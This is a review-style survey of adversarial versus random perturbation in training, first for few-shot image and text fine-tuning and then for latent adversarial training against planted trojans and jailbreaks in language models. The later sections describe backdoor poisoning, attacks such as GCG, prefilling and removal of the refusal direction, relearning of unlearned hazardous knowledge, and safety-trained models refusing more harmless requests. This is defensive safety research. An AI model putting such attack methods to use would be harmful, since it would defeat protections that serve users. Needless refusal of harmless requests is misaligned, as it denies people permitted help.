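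Hu and Ma's results on the miniImageNet classes held out from training help to separate the effect of scarce labels from that of a new domain, because only the labels are scarce there and the domain stays the same. AFA still improved on the plain GNN. But in the 1-shot test, the random version of the method did slightly better than AFA, although the random version was clearly worse on the eight new domains. So the advantage of adversarial over random style changes appeared when the domain changed, and not merely because labels were few.

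Gains from style perturbation did not consistently shrink between the 1-shot and 5-shot tests, although they should have if it mainly compensated for scarce labels. AFA's gain grew from 3.8 to 5.4 points with the matching network, and StyleAdv's from 4.5 to 4.9 points over the published GNN. SRasP's gain over its own baseline fell from 4.7 to 3.7 points, though the share of errors it removed rose slightly.

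Yi and colleagues also tested noise during fine-tuning, the stage where data is scarce. With one labelled image per class, adding random tokens lowered average accuracy from 54.5% to 54.0%, while adding *learnable* tokens raised it to 56.0%. They conclude that noise suppresses domain-specific information, which helps before fine-tuning on the new domain but hurts during it. The natural next test would be an adversarial perturbation during the same fine-tuning, with its strength chosen without extra labels from the target domain.

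## Results in fine-tuning language models on small text datasets

Adversarial perturbation usually improves language models fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled sentences, most often by one to three points. But random noise has done about as well in most direct comparisons since 2020, and it takes less compute.

### Why text methods perturb embeddings

A text model receives each token (a word or part of a word) as a position in a vocabulary list, so a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The embedding table then turns each position into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Miyato and colleagues perturb this vector because it is the first place in the model where a small continuous change is possible.

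A word embedding is a hidden activation for which g, the lower part of the network, is only a lookup table. It has the same scale problem as any other hidden activation. A perturbed embedding matches no word, so someone who attacks a model by typing text cannot produce one. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed perturbing embeddings purely as a regulariser.

The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money. At a deeper layer, g has already combined each word with its context, so a shift there could change how the model processes a whole phrase.

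The shifts to word embeddings are usually too small to turn a word into a synonym. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest word to each noisy vector. At the noise strengths they used in training, the nearest word was always the original. Such noise can only make the output steadier around the words in the training set, so it cannot teach a model that "film" and "movie" mean the same thing. An adversarial perturbation could come closer to another word by concentrating the same total shift on a single token.

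Adversarial training also changes the word embedding table. After ordinary training on film reviews, Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since both words fit the same sentences. Adding random noise during training did not change this. After adversarial training, "bad" fell to 19th place, so the embeddings were further apart for two words that would reverse a review's verdict if confused.

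### Perturbing with and without labels

Miyato and colleagues compared two objectives. The first adds the loss on the true label at the shifted embedding, as in the methods for images. The second is virtual adversarial training, the label-free method that Shinoda and colleagues used on digits. It penalises the largest change in the model's own predictions:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,h+\delta)\big),\qquad D(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

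Here p(·|h) is the list of class probabilities the model outputs for h, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical.

In the running example, with w = (1, −1) and h = (2, 1), the score of 1 gives the positive class a probability of 0.731. Within a budget of 0.5, lowering the score to 0.293 gives a divergence of 0.054, and raising it to 1.707 gives 0.044. The label-free adversary chooses the larger divergence, so it lowers the score whatever the true label is. If the label were −1, that shift would move the prediction towards the correct answer, and the penalty would push the classifier to keep its incorrect prediction.

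They first trained their recurrent network to predict the next word, then trained it to classify with each objective. The table gives test error.

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 17.9% | – | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 7.40% | – | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 6.24% | – | 5.61% | 5.54% |
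| IMDB | 25,000 | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.85% | 0.79% | 0.76% |

The label-based adversary reduced errors by 16% on IMDB and 12% on DBpedia, but by only 6% on Rotten Tomatoes, the smallest set. The tasks differ, but these results show no sign that the benefit grows as data becomes scarcer. Virtual adversarial training increased errors on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on its 7.9 million unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on a few thousand short labelled ones.

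On IMDB, random noise reduced the error by about a sixth as much as label-based adversarial perturbations did. When training also used the unlabelled reviews, random noise cut the error to 6.78%, a reduction about two-fifths as large as that from virtual adversarial perturbations. As in the image experiments, stronger noise might have closed more of the gap.

### FreeLB and SMART

Two methods from 2019 brought the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, language models with roughly 100 to 360 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, kept the label-based objective but trained on every step of the adversary's search:

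1. Draw a small random δ for the embeddings.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards. Store the gradient for the weights, and use the gradient for δ to move δ uphill within the budget.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K stored weight gradients, then update the weights once with their average.

This approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal I_t}L\big(f(h+\delta_t),y\big)\right],$$

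where 𝓘ₜ is the region within budget that δ can reach in t steps from its random start. With K = 3, one of the three weight gradients comes from random noise alone, so FreeLB is partly a random-noise method. It takes nine units of computation, three times as many as ordinary training.

Dropout complicates the search for an adversarial perturbation because it switches off different units at each step, so each step is computed on a different network. When Zhu and colleagues kept the same units off for every step of a search, the median score rose from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE and from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, both small tasks.

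Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used the label-free form on labelled examples and added a second penalty:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_S\big(f_\theta(h+\delta),f_\theta(h)\big)+\mu\,D_S\big(f_\theta(h),f_{\tilde\theta}(h)\big)$$

D_S adds the divergences in both directions, and θ̃ is a running average of earlier weights. The last term, which contains no perturbation, discourages the model from changing its predictions quickly during fine-tuning and so helps it keep what it learned in pretraining. The search for δ has to start from random noise, because at δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

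### Small tasks beside large ones

Both groups tested on GLUE, a collection of English tasks whose datasets vary widely in size. The smallest three in the table are RTE (whether one sentence implies another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The scores are for RoBERTa-large on development data. They are percentages, except for CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

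| Task | Training examples | Ordinary, as published | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.9 | 91.4 | – |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

The table omits SMART's MRPC result because the two papers label the published score differently, one as accuracy and the other as F1. FreeLB gained 0.5 to 3.1 points on the three small tasks and 0.3 to 0.4 on the four large ones. SMART gained 5.4 points on RTE, 2.6 on CoLA and at most 0.9 on the large tasks. The difference between small and large tasks is less clear for FreeLB when measured by the share of errors removed, which was 11% on RTE, 5% on MRPC and 11% on SST-2, a task with 67,000 examples.

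On hidden test data, FreeLB raised BERT-base from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE but lowered both of its MRPC scores by about a point. Zhu and colleagues also submitted RoBERTa ensembles that had first trained on MNLI, a large task closely related to RTE. FreeLB raised their RTE score by only 0.5 points, from 88.2% to 88.7%. The smaller gain is consistent with perturbation helping less when related data is plentiful, though combining several models could also have reduced it.

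RTE scores are very noisy. The development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so each pair changes the score by 0.36 points, and sampling error alone is about two points. Over five runs of ordinary training, Zhu and colleagues got a median of 85.6% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. FreeLB scored 2.5 points above that median but only 1.5 points above the published baseline score.

Jiang and colleagues removed the parts of SMART one at a time, using BERT-base:

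| Training | RTE | MRPC (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| Penalty on changing predictions only | 70.8 | 90.8 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2 | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| Both | 71.2 | 91.3 | 85.6 |

On RTE, the smallest task, the penalty that involves no perturbation accounted for 7.3 points of SMART's 7.7-point gain, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on the adversary. When the adversarial penalty was added, the model classified only one more sentence pair correctly. On MNLI, which has about 150 times as much data, adding it gained 0.8 points. Either penalty may work mainly by keeping the model close to its pretrained state.

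Models that were less sensitive to small shifts in their embeddings were not always more accurate. Zhu and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss that such a shift could cause on correctly classified examples. On MRPC, the median rise was 0.0036 with FreeLB and 0.0102 with ordinary training, yet the FreeLB model scored 91.17% and the ordinary one 91.67%. On CoLA, the median rise was about 20 times larger with standard PGD than with ordinary training, but the score was also higher, at 70.8 compared with 69.9.

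### Cutting the training set to a fraction

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on subsets of different sizes from a single dataset, so that differences between tasks would not affect the comparison. They used SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and started from MT-DNN, a version of BERT already trained on several related tasks.

| SNLI training examples | BERT | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
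|---|---|---|---|
| 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| 54,936 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| 549,367 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.6% |

SMART's gain was 0.6 points with 549 examples, peaked at 0.8 with 5,493 and fell to 0.1 with the full set. On SciTail, a set of science questions, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points with 23 to 23,596 examples. These gains are small compared with the 29.6 points that earlier training on several related tasks added at 549 examples. That earlier training also used SMART, so the comparison does not isolate SMART's effect on the small set.

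Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) report much larger gains in *HyPe*, which adds random noise to the input of every transformer layer and turns dropout off. They cut each GLUE task to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with three random seeds. Uniform noise raised the average score from 73.0 to 81.0. With the full training sets of the four large tasks, it raised the average by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 90.6% to 90.3%.

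Four of the nine scores (RTE, CoLA and the two MNLI test sets) account for 95% of the gain, so it is weaker evidence that the noise makes up for scarce data than it appears. On these four, ordinary training varied by 7 to 12 points between seeds, which suggests that some runs failed. With 1,000 MNLI examples, ordinary training averaged 60.9% with a standard deviation of 11.9, while training with noise averaged 80.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7. Where ordinary training was stable, the noise made little difference. SST-2 went from 92.47% to 92.51%, and QNLI from 84.94% to 84.86%. The noise mostly prevented failed runs, which a lower learning rate or a few restarts might also do.

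### Random noise in place of the adversary

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept SMART's label-free penalty but drew δ at random. Their method, R3F, needs one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass. By their count it takes four units of computation, against three for ordinary training and at least six for SMART or FreeLB. They ran each method ten times with RoBERTa-large and reported these medians:

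| Task | Ordinary, improved recipe | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 87.4 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.1 |

R3F scored higher than SMART on four of the five tasks but lower on RTE, the smallest. SMART's best RTE score was also higher, at 92.0% against R3F's 88.5%. SMART's median on MRPC is below even the 84.4% from the standard recipe, so those runs may have used poor settings. The improved recipe, which trains for longer and corrects a bias in the optimiser, raised the MRPC median by 4.7 points without any perturbation.

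In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds per method, which gives firmer evidence than fewer runs would. Their method, LNSR, adds Gaussian noise at one layer and penalises the squared change in the output of each layer above it. The table gives means and standard deviations, and includes STS-B, a sentence-similarity task with 7,000 training examples.

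| Task | Ordinary | SMART | LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.1 ± 1.8 | 72.2 ± 2.4 | 73.3 ± 1.6 |
| MRPC | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 88.5 ± 0.6 |
| CoLA | 60.5 ± 1.5 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 63.4 ± 1.1 |
| STS-B | 89.4 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 90.2 ± 0.3 |

With this many runs, SMART's lead over ordinary training is clearly larger than the variation between seeds on RTE, CoLA and STS-B, but not on MRPC. LNSR did at least as well as SMART on all four tasks, and clearly better on MRPC. Adversarial perturbation therefore helps on small tasks but is apparently not necessary.

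The algebra of the penalty helps to explain why. Under an ordinary loss, random noise penalises only curvature, but a consistency penalty squares the change in output, so upward and downward changes add up. Hua and colleagues show that the average penalty then contains the squared gradient. For a single output score z and noise with standard deviation σ in every entry,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z(h+\delta)-z(h))^2\big]\approx\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_h z\rVert^2.$$

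An adversary with a Euclidean budget of ε produces a penalty of ε²‖∇_h z‖². In the running example, random noise with σ = 0.1 and an adversary with ε = 0.1 both give an average penalty of 0.02, although the noise vector is longer. Tuning λ can therefore make random and adversarial training nearly equivalent. They differ more with several outputs, because the adversary perturbs the activations in the most sensitive direction, while noise averages over all directions.

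This does not fully explain R3F, whose noise is extremely weak. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a σ of 0.00001, which is also the limit Jiang and colleagues set for each entry in SMART. A 50-token sentence in RoBERTa-large has 51,200 embedding entries. If their gradients are similar in size, SMART's shift changes the output about 226 times as much as R3F's noise does, which makes the squared penalty about 51,200 times as large. The two methods use similar values of λ, so λ cannot offset this difference.

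Dropout may explain R3F's success. If R3F's two forward passes switched off different units, most of the difference between their outputs came from dropout rather than from the noise. R3F would then resemble R-Drop, which penalises the difference caused by dropout. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, R-Drop came within 0.15 points of their method of adding noise to hidden activations, on average over four small tasks. R3F's success would still be evidence that random disturbance helps, but not that noise in the embeddings does.

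The strongest evidence for adversarial perturbation over random noise is still the IMDB experiment, where both adversarial methods beat both kinds of random noise. However, when the experiment used only labelled data, it applied the random noise in an ordinary loss rather than a consistency penalty. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) nevertheless includes R3F among its baselines and omits FreeLB and SMART, on the grounds that R3F had outperformed them.

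### Noisy embeddings in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on requests paired with good answers. Jain and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings during this stage and kept the ordinary loss, with no consistency penalty. Their method, NEFTune, draws each entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the length of an embedding. This scaling keeps the length of the whole noise vector at about α/√3, regardless of the number of tokens. With α = 5, 100 tokens and embeddings of length 4,096, no embedding entry changes by more than 0.008.

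The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 29.8% to 64.7% after training on the Alpaca dataset, and by 7.5 to 9.3 points on three other datasets. With ChatGPT as the judge, the Alpaca gain was only 14 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise affected the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

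Length accounts for part of the improvement. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and NEFTune increased the average answer after Alpaca training from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues tested this on the earlier LLaMA-1:

| LLaMA-1 trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary, with a request for a long, comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
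| Ordinary, forced to continue | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Asking the model for a longer answer achieved just over half of NEFTune's gain, even though the answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Forcing the model to continue past the natural end of its answer achieved little, but the resulting text is a poor control for a well-developed long answer. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs, the researchers themselves acted as judges, preferring NEFTune 88 times and declaring 22 ties. NEFTune also raised the loss on the training data and slightly lowered it on a different instruction dataset, which is better evidence of reduced overfitting.

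Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with FreeLB. On LLaMA-1-7B, with ChatGPT as the judge, ordinary training scored 62.3%, tuned FreeLB 63.5% and NEFTune 67.5%. Tom Goldstein is an author of both methods, so unfamiliarity with FreeLB probably doesn't explain its lower score. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset of 70,000 examples, and the measure favours longer answers.

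These results don't show that NEFTune works best on small datasets. Among the three datasets other than Alpaca, the gain was 8.6 points on the smallest, which has 25,000 questions, and 9.3 and 7.5 points on the other two, which have 70,000 examples each. The gains were smaller when Jain and colleagues trained only small matrices added to a compressed model, a common way to save memory. With this method, LLaMA-1-30B's win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.1% at best.

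### Newer models and deeper layers

NEFTune remains in use on much smaller datasets. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to finding names, dates and amounts of money in financial text, training on 80% of 1,693 annotated sentences. It combines the noise with LoRA's small trainable matrices, a set-up in which Jain and colleagues saw weaker gains. Separating their effects would take runs with several random seeds, with and without the noise, because a test set of one tenth of the data has only about 170 sentences.

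Researchers have continued to perturb deeper layers mainly in safety work. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes fine-tuning with random noise in selected hidden layers, then blending the fine-tuned model with the original. The blending is meant to keep accuracy on commonsense questions within 0.05 of its starting value, rather than to improve it.

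In the experiments that aimed at accuracy, Miyato, Zhu and Jiang perturbed embeddings adversarially, while Yuan's and Hua's methods for perturbing deeper layers used random noise. It is therefore still unknown whether adversarial perturbation of a deeper layer would do better on a small text dataset. Hua and colleagues give one reason to try it. They found that in pretrained BERT, noise introduced at a lower layer faded over the next few layers but became erratic near the top, where more accurate models usually resisted it better.

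## Results in training language models against unseen failures

A developer who wants a language model to behave safely usually has plenty of text, but few or no examples of the inputs that will make the model misbehave once deployed. For instance, the model might contain a trojan, a behaviour that someone planted through poisoned training data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, the training set contains no example of the failure. Experiments on latent adversarial training (LAT) therefore mostly measure how well a model resists new types of failure, not how accurate it becomes after training on a small dataset, which was the aim of perturbing embeddings in text fine-tuning.

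### Searching for the failure inside the network

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed perturbing hidden activations to expose failures whose triggers are unknown. One of the post's examples is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An adversary that can change only the input would have to solve the problem, but one that can change the hidden activations only has to find and activate the part of the network that detects a solution. The model then misbehaves, the loss rises, and training can correct the behaviour even though nobody has found the triggering input.

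Casper and colleagues add that hidden activations represent an input in a more compressed and abstract form, which may make failures easier to find there. Any change to the input also changes the hidden activations, so an adversary with a large enough budget can reproduce the effect of any input. The adversary can also create activations that no input produces. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for safety, because it may make up for inputs that developers don't think of.

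An adversary that can change activations without limit can always make the model fail. If the model must never write the word "kill", the adversary can shift the last layer's activations until the model writes it, and the model learns nothing useful from the training. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

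One commenter on the post objected that changing a model's internal state selectively is no easier than searching for a harmful input, but gave no argument. Another described a case where it could be just as hard. Suppose one activation becomes very large when the input contains the factors of a certain huge number, and otherwise stays small. An adversary that may change each activation only slightly cannot raise this one far enough. It would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The second commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could put all of the change into one activation. The L2 limits in later experiments allow this.

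A gradient-based search can also miss such a switch. Suppose s measures the evidence for a trigger and is 0 on ordinary inputs, and a rectified linear unit outputs max(0, s − 10). A small change to s leaves the output at 0, so the gradient with respect to s is zero. If the adversary perturbs the unit's output instead, the gradient can reveal the switch. Whether the adversary finds the failure can therefore depend on which layer it perturbs.

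Other commenters asked whether training might make dangerous switches harder to find instead of removing them. Jermyn agreed that the training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that the result would be real robustness. Jermyn also thought that LAT would come too late for a model that had already learned to deceive reliably.

### Training without examples of the failure

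Casper and colleagues tested LAT on three tasks. They planted eight trojans in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial perturbations to the inputs, adversarial perturbations to the hidden activations, or random noise in the hidden activations. For text, the input adversary perturbed the word embeddings.

| Task | Model | Layer perturbed in LAT | Unseen failures, besides trojans |
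|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | output of the last residual block | 18 other kinds of image attack |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | misleading texts written by people |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | harmful text from earlier training |

They ran each method with several budgets, saved the model at several points, and looked for the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance. On images, LAT produced all of the best trade-offs. They also varied the strength of the random noise, which makes it a fairer control than the single noise level in most image experiments. They summarised the trade-offs by the area under the curve joining the best ones. LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-space training did, both for the 18 new attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans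 triggered by a natural feature of the photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%.

LAT's advantage was also small in text classification, at 1.1% for the misleading texts and 1.0% for the trojans. In text generation, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbation when fine-tuning used one collection of conversations but worse when it used another, although the trojans were the same. On the second collection, LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text.

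Some of the training made the models less robust. Input-space training left the image network more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks in most of the saved checkpoints. All three methods sometimes strengthened a trojan in the language model, depending on the settings and when training stopped, and a developer who did not know the trigger would have no way to notice.

The choice of layer also favours LAT, because Casper and colleagues tried several and kept one that gave high clean and robust performance, whereas input-space training has no layer to choose. A developer with no examples of the failure could not measure robust performance against it. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than input-space training. Scaling the perturbation to each unit's usual variation made no clear difference in these fine-tuning runs.

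LAT usually preserved clean performance better than input-space training did, but input-space training preserves it poorly in image networks. The experiments did not include fine-tuning without perturbations, so they do not show whether LAT improves on ordinary training.

### Steering towards a specified behaviour

An adversary that only makes a refusal less likely can succeed by making the model write nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead steer the model towards a specified bad behaviour. For a harmful request, let c be a refusal and r a harmful reply. Their targeted adversary looks for the perturbation δ within budget that minimises

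$$-\log P(r\mid h+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is small when the harmful reply is likely, and the second is small when the refusal is unlikely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can only refuse, comply or write nonsense, and that a perturbation cuts the probability of refusal to 0.1. An untargeted adversary's loss is then 2.30, however the remaining 0.9 is split between compliance and nonsense. The targeted adversary's objective is 4.71 if the probability of compliance is 0.01 and 0.27 if it is 0.85, so minimising it favours the perturbation that produces compliance.

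The model then learns to refuse under that perturbation, and trains on ordinary conversations to stay helpful. Targeted LAT therefore needs examples of the bad behaviour, but not of the unusual inputs that trigger it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports that targeted LAT usually uses 4,947 harmful requests and 165,297 harmless ones for training.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average success rate across six tests: direct requests, PAIR, prefilling, AutoPrompt, GCG and many-shot prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 1.

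| Training | Average attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 63.8% | 0.839 |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 63.9% | 0.836 |
| Refusal training with targeted LAT | 1.8% | 61.3% | 0.829 |

Refusal training without an adversary accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. LAT removed most of the remaining vulnerability but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. LAT's gain includes the effect of perturbing the embeddings as well as the hidden layers. On Llama-2-7B, perturbing the embeddings alone cut average attack success from 15.2% to about 1.7%, which left little room for improvement from perturbing the hidden layers. Perturbing the hidden layers too lowered that model's MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586.

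On Llama 3, training with an untargeted adversary harmed general performance less than training with a targeted one. It protected the model about as well or slightly worse in most tests, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

Estimates of how much targeted LAT reduces general ability differ widely, and a single measure of helpfulness can evidently miss serious damage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 2 still answered 96% of harmless requests, against 98% before training. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, report that Llama 2's score on a different set of harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and that its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4% to 7.7%.

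Sheshadri and colleagues' trojan experiment comes closest to the situation Jermyn described. They trained five language models with planted trojans to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers. On one model, this training alone raised the average harmlessness score with the trigger present from −7.0 to −1.3, while adding LAT raised it to 2.8. Without the trigger, the scores were similar, at 4.1 and 3.9. LAT worked better on all five models and usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point, though in one run that used guessed triggers it lowered them by 2.3. The adversary targeted a kind of behaviour that was known in general terms, so the results are evidence about unknown triggers rather than unknown behaviours.

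Researchers removed hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from a language model, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on just two examples. When the removal had not used LAT, this retraining closed about 75% of the gap to the original model. When it had, the retraining closed 60%, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not stop most of it from returning.

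None of these tests compared LAT with random hidden noise, so they do not show how much of the benefit depends on the adversary.

### How LAT changes refusal inside the model

In a model that has learned to refuse, the average hidden activation for harmful requests differs from the average for harmless ones. Researchers call this difference the refusal direction, and removing it from the activations often stops the model from refusing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the standard model, one trained with embedding perturbation, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They computed each version's refusal direction from 100 pairs of requests, removed it at every layer, and sent each version 520 harmful requests.

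When a direction was removed from the model's activations at every layer, the version trained with embedding perturbation still refused 38.1% of requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard version and 16.9% for the version trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). The difference between the standard and LAT versions could be due to chance, but LAT was clearly worse than embedding perturbation. Training the model to resist small perturbations at one layer did not make it resist this attack. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so the weakness matters mainly for models with downloadable weights.

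Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. They used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which activations for harmful and harmless requests differ. The first two accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT version, 54% in the standard version and 49% in the version with embedding perturbation. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to 20%. The refusal direction taken from the LAT version was also the most effective for attacking all three versions. LAT made the model slightly more resistant to attacks using the standard version's direction, though Abbas and colleagues do not consider that improvement definitive.

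### Whether one target is enough

Targeted LAT repeatedly steers the model towards similar harmful replies. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed A-FAN, argue that this covers too few of the ways a model can fail. A real failure might take the form of role-play, code or a reply in another language.

Their adversary learns 512 directions and adds each in turn to the hidden activations at an early layer. For every direction v_k, it measures the average shift c_k that results at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, of the matrix of shifts:

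$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\;\big\lVert[c_1,\dots,c_K]\big\rVert_*\qquad\text{with every } \lVert v_k\rVert=1$$

If two directions each cause a shift of length 1, the nuclear norm is 1.41 when the shifts are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular. The objective therefore favours shifts that are large and different from one another. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under these perturbations and to answer harmless ones as before. This takes 1,000 harmful requests but no examples of harmful replies.

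The table shows the average harmfulness score over seven tests (lower is safer) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
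| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Both methods made the models safer, less accurate and more likely to refuse harmless requests, but the side effects were smaller without a target. The refusal figures call for some caution because the training data included 1,000 other requests from the same collection as the test requests.

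On CodeChameleon, a test that uses computer code, targeted LAT lowered the three models' scores only from 22–26 to 19–23, while the target-free method lowered them to 6–9. This is the clearest sign that targeted LAT covers a narrow range of failures. But training towards a single target carries over to some new failures. For example, targeted LAT cut Qwen's score on a multilingual test from 15.8 to 6.4.

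Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen in four ways that differed only in the adversary. With no adversary, the model learned the training refusals fastest but remained the most vulnerable. One targeted direction helped, and the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the directions matters, not their number. However, going from one targeted direction to 64 untargeted ones changes number, diversity and targeting at once. Comparing 64 similar directions with 64 dissimilar ones would isolate diversity.

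*MixAT* (2025) similarly criticises embedding perturbation and LAT. According to the paper, they take less compute than searching for harmful prompts in actual text, but are of limited use against a wide range of such prompts. Its method combines continuous perturbations with real prompts to cover more of them.

### Training fewer weights

He and colleagues applied LAT to language-model classifiers, whose clean accuracy is easy to measure. Their more efficient version leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small correction to its hidden activations. This correction is low-rank, meaning it can act in just a few directions, and has about 0.01% as many weights as the full model. Training only the correction and using a pruned copy of the model to compute perturbations saves 29.6% of the computation per step on average. Each cell below gives clean accuracy on IMDB film reviews,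 then the success rate of GCG attacks.

| Model | No defence | Full LAT | Low-rank version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98%, 97% | 95%, 2% | 98%, 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100%, 99% | 95%, 10% | 98%, 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97%, 97% | 96%, 14% | 94%, 33% |

Full LAT lowered clean accuracy on all three models by one to five points, whereas Miyato and colleagues improved accuracy on IMDB by perturbing embeddings. The newer models had almost no errors left to fix, and an adversary strong enough to protect against attacks may also be too strong to help with ordinary reviews. The accuracy of 100% suggests that the test sample was small, so differences of a point or two mean little.

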